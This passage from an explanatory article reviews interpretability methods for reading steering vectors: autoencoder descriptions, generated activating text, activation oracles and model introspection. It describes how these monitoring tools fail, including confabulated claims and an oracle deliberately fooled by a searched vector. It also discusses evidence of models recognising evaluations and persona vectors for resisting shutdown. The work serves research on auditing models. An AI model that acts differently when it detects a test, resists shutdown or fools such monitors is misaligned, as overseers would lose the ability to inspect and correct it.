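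These tests are hard to interpret because the verbalizer can make its own inferences. If an activation contained only traces of "night shift", "ward" and "chart", the verbalizer could infer that the user was a nurse even if the target model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could describe structure the activation doesn't contain. The tests therefore show that an activation holds enough information to infer the trait, but not that the target model inferred it.

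### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model extract the descriptions' claims about the text and check them. Claims were more often right when they concerned a passage's theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

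All these checks concern the input text, which anyone can read. They can't verify a claim that the model represents the nurse as guilty, because there is nothing to compare that claim with.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that extended training could reduce performance on some auditing tasks, which test whether descriptions reveal, for example, hidden knowledge or an undisclosed fabrication.

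A likely reason is that training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, which they can do without being accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on 40 conversations, with eight distractor descriptions for each. The descriptions identified their own activation perfectly when the distractors described other activations. When the distractors were fluent accounts of the same activation with one claim made false, the paper reports "identification without discrimination". For a guilt vector, the false claim might be about whether the nurse learned about the chart before or after giving the dose.

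The same problem affects the evidence that these descriptions reveal evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned a test more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after Claude had rewritten the evaluation prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the results would be the same if the activation encoded artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. For example, one published rewrite turns a chemistry question with four lettered options into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. Devbunova's standard probe would also have responded to that change.

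### Generating text that activates a vector

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues published a method that generates text that strongly activates a vector, rather than a description of the vector. A trained copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6 27B, receives the vector at a placeholder token and generates the text. The researchers then run the original model on this text and compute the cosine similarity between the vector and the activation at each token. They use reinforcement learning to train the copy to raise the highest similarity, which requires no human labels.

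The method was tested on steering vectors of two kinds, difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench and 119 vectors trained for persona traits such as narcissism or resistance to being shut down. For each vector, a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts and chose the concept from ten candidates, so random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| What the judge saw | AxBench concepts identified | Personas identified |
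|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Autoencoder descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of the J-lens word list | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Most strongly activating web texts | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New texts labelled with the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The generated texts and the autoencoder descriptions did about equally well, and neither difference between them was statistically significant. This is impressive because the writer's training included no steering vectors.

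But the judge only had to recover the label of the contrast set, and a vector that encodes only cues associated with a concept can pass that test. If a guilt vector encoded only crime words, the generated texts would be full of them, and the judge would probably still choose "guilt" over nine unrelated concepts. A harder test would include "vocabulary of crime" and "remorseful tone" among the candidates.

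Readers can also overlook an obvious cue. For a vector built from structured lists, all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were political, and the judge based its answer on their subject rather than their format. Similarly, a reader looking for guilt could miss that every generated story was in the first person.

### Checking the generated text

Anyone with access to the original model can run it on a generated text and measure the similarity again. This is an advantage over a description, because the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or a second trained model. The measurement confirms that the text activates the vector but doesn't show which part of the text is responsible.

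Editing the text could help show which attributes the vector encodes. The guilt vector in the earlier example had 0.8 parts culpability, 0.7 parts crime words and 0.5 parts remorse. Ignoring whatever all texts have in common, a story with all three attributes would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with this vector. The table shows how edits to the story would change the similarity, and how the same edits would change it if the vector encoded only culpability.

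| Story | Similarity to the mixed vector | Similarity to a pure culpability vector |
|---|---|---|
| Remorseful culprit, crime words | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Remorseful culprit, no crime words | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Remorseful innocent person, crime words | 0.72 | 0 |

Removing the crime words lowers the similarity if they are part of the vector and raises it if they are not. Real edits would give less clear results because attribute directions overlap, but this test needs only the original model and a few rewritten stories.

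The similarity score can also be insensitive to the claim that matters. One prompt asked for the capital of the largest island nation by area, without naming Indonesia. From the activation at the end of the prompt, the writer produced similar questions that named Indonesia in seven of eight attempts, while the autoencoder guessed Australia or New Zealand. Both kinds of text had similar scores. In the generated questions, similarity peaked at the final word "at" and was close to zero at "Indonesia", so the score depended on how the question ended and hardly at all on the country.

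This was one of 92 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The generated texts named the missing step in 50% of cases, compared with 82% for the autoencoder and 21% for the J-lens at the same layer. On 102 short passages about an unstated concept, the corresponding figures were 28%, 48% and 11%. One passage describes a ration book in a drawer and letters that stopped after a telegram, and the generated text mentions the war. A guilt vector would need to capture this kind of inference, but as with the user traits, the writer may have supplied the last step itself.

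The generated texts also vary less than the strongest examples from a collection of web pages, so they may show only part of what a vector encodes. For about 11% of the sparse autoencoder features tested, eight attempts usually failed to produce any text that activated the feature. Failures were especially common for features related to lists and tables, which makes the method less useful for finding format cues.

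### A vector that fooled an activation oracle

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the gender of the user?" The oracle receives the activations at placeholder tokens alongside the question. Its training tasks include classifying activations, predicting the surrounding text and answering questions about hidden instructions.

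An oracle can build a plausible answer around the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change the scores of oracles they trained by 10% in either direction. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. Users also can't rely on how sure an oracle sounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that in steered oracles, internal signs of uncertainty didn't show up in the confidence they expressed.

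The 2026 post *Dreaming Vectors* tried to fool an oracle for Gemma 2 9B. It first used gradient descent to find a vector that made the oracle answer "Bird", with a probability above 99%, when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about. Adding this vector to Gemma made it name five birds when asked for five animals. The post then searched for another vector that had the same effect on the oracle but changed Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts as little as possible. With that vector added at the same strength, Gemma named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times that strength, the output became repetitive but still included no birds.

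So an oracle can report a concept with near certainty even when adding the vector has no visible effect on the behaviour being tested. The result held in three attempts for birds but was unreliable for other concepts, and the author estimates that even the vectors meant to steer worked only about 40% of the time. The misleading vector was also found by deliberate search, so the result doesn't show how often an oracle would misdescribe an ordinary difference of means. But ordinary vectors can also contain components that later layers ignore, and an oracle might describe those.

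The vectors that did steer were very different from those made by contrastive activation addition for the same concepts, with nearly all cosine similarities below 0.05. The oracle still recognised the concept in both kinds. One vector optimised for the answer "man" also made Gemma reply in Dutch, which a question about gender would not have revealed.

### Asking the steered model

Researchers can also add a vector to a model and ask the model what they added. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) first ran this experiment, telling the model that researchers may inject a "thought" and asking whether it detects one and what it is about. If a model could inspect the vector and report "guilt", the report would be useful evidence about the vector's content.

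Detecting an injected vector and naming its concept seem to depend on separate processes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. It never reported an injection when there was none. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of the concept injected. Correct naming also fell sharply when the injection stopped before the reply began. The correct answers therefore probably came from ordinary steering, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept. If so, the answer "guilt" provides much the same evidence as a logit-lens list.

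In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel questioned what the detections themselves show. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections with some success, often reported an injection here too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

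Some evidence suggests that models can recover more than this. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The recovered concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected ones with a prompt explaining that introspection was possible, and 0.61 bits without that prompt. Perfect recovery of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being steered towards its name.

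### Testing a description

A description is more informative when researchers use it to predict the effect of an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and used the difference between the two as a steering vector. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and changing the description to a mouse rhyme made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. A vector that only promoted the word "mouse" could explain much of this result.

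Another edit is harder to explain that way. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit added no odd numbers for the vector to promote. The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the result would show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

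For guilt, the corresponding edit would change "the nurse knew the chart was wrong" to "the nurse did not know". If the resulting vector made the model assign less blame without changing its answers about the patient's danger, the description would have identified something relevant to culpability. But the reconstructor would have produced that vector from the edited sentence, and the model might not use the same direction when it reads the nurse's story on its own.

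The descriptions have been most useful for finding unsuspected causes of a model's behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.
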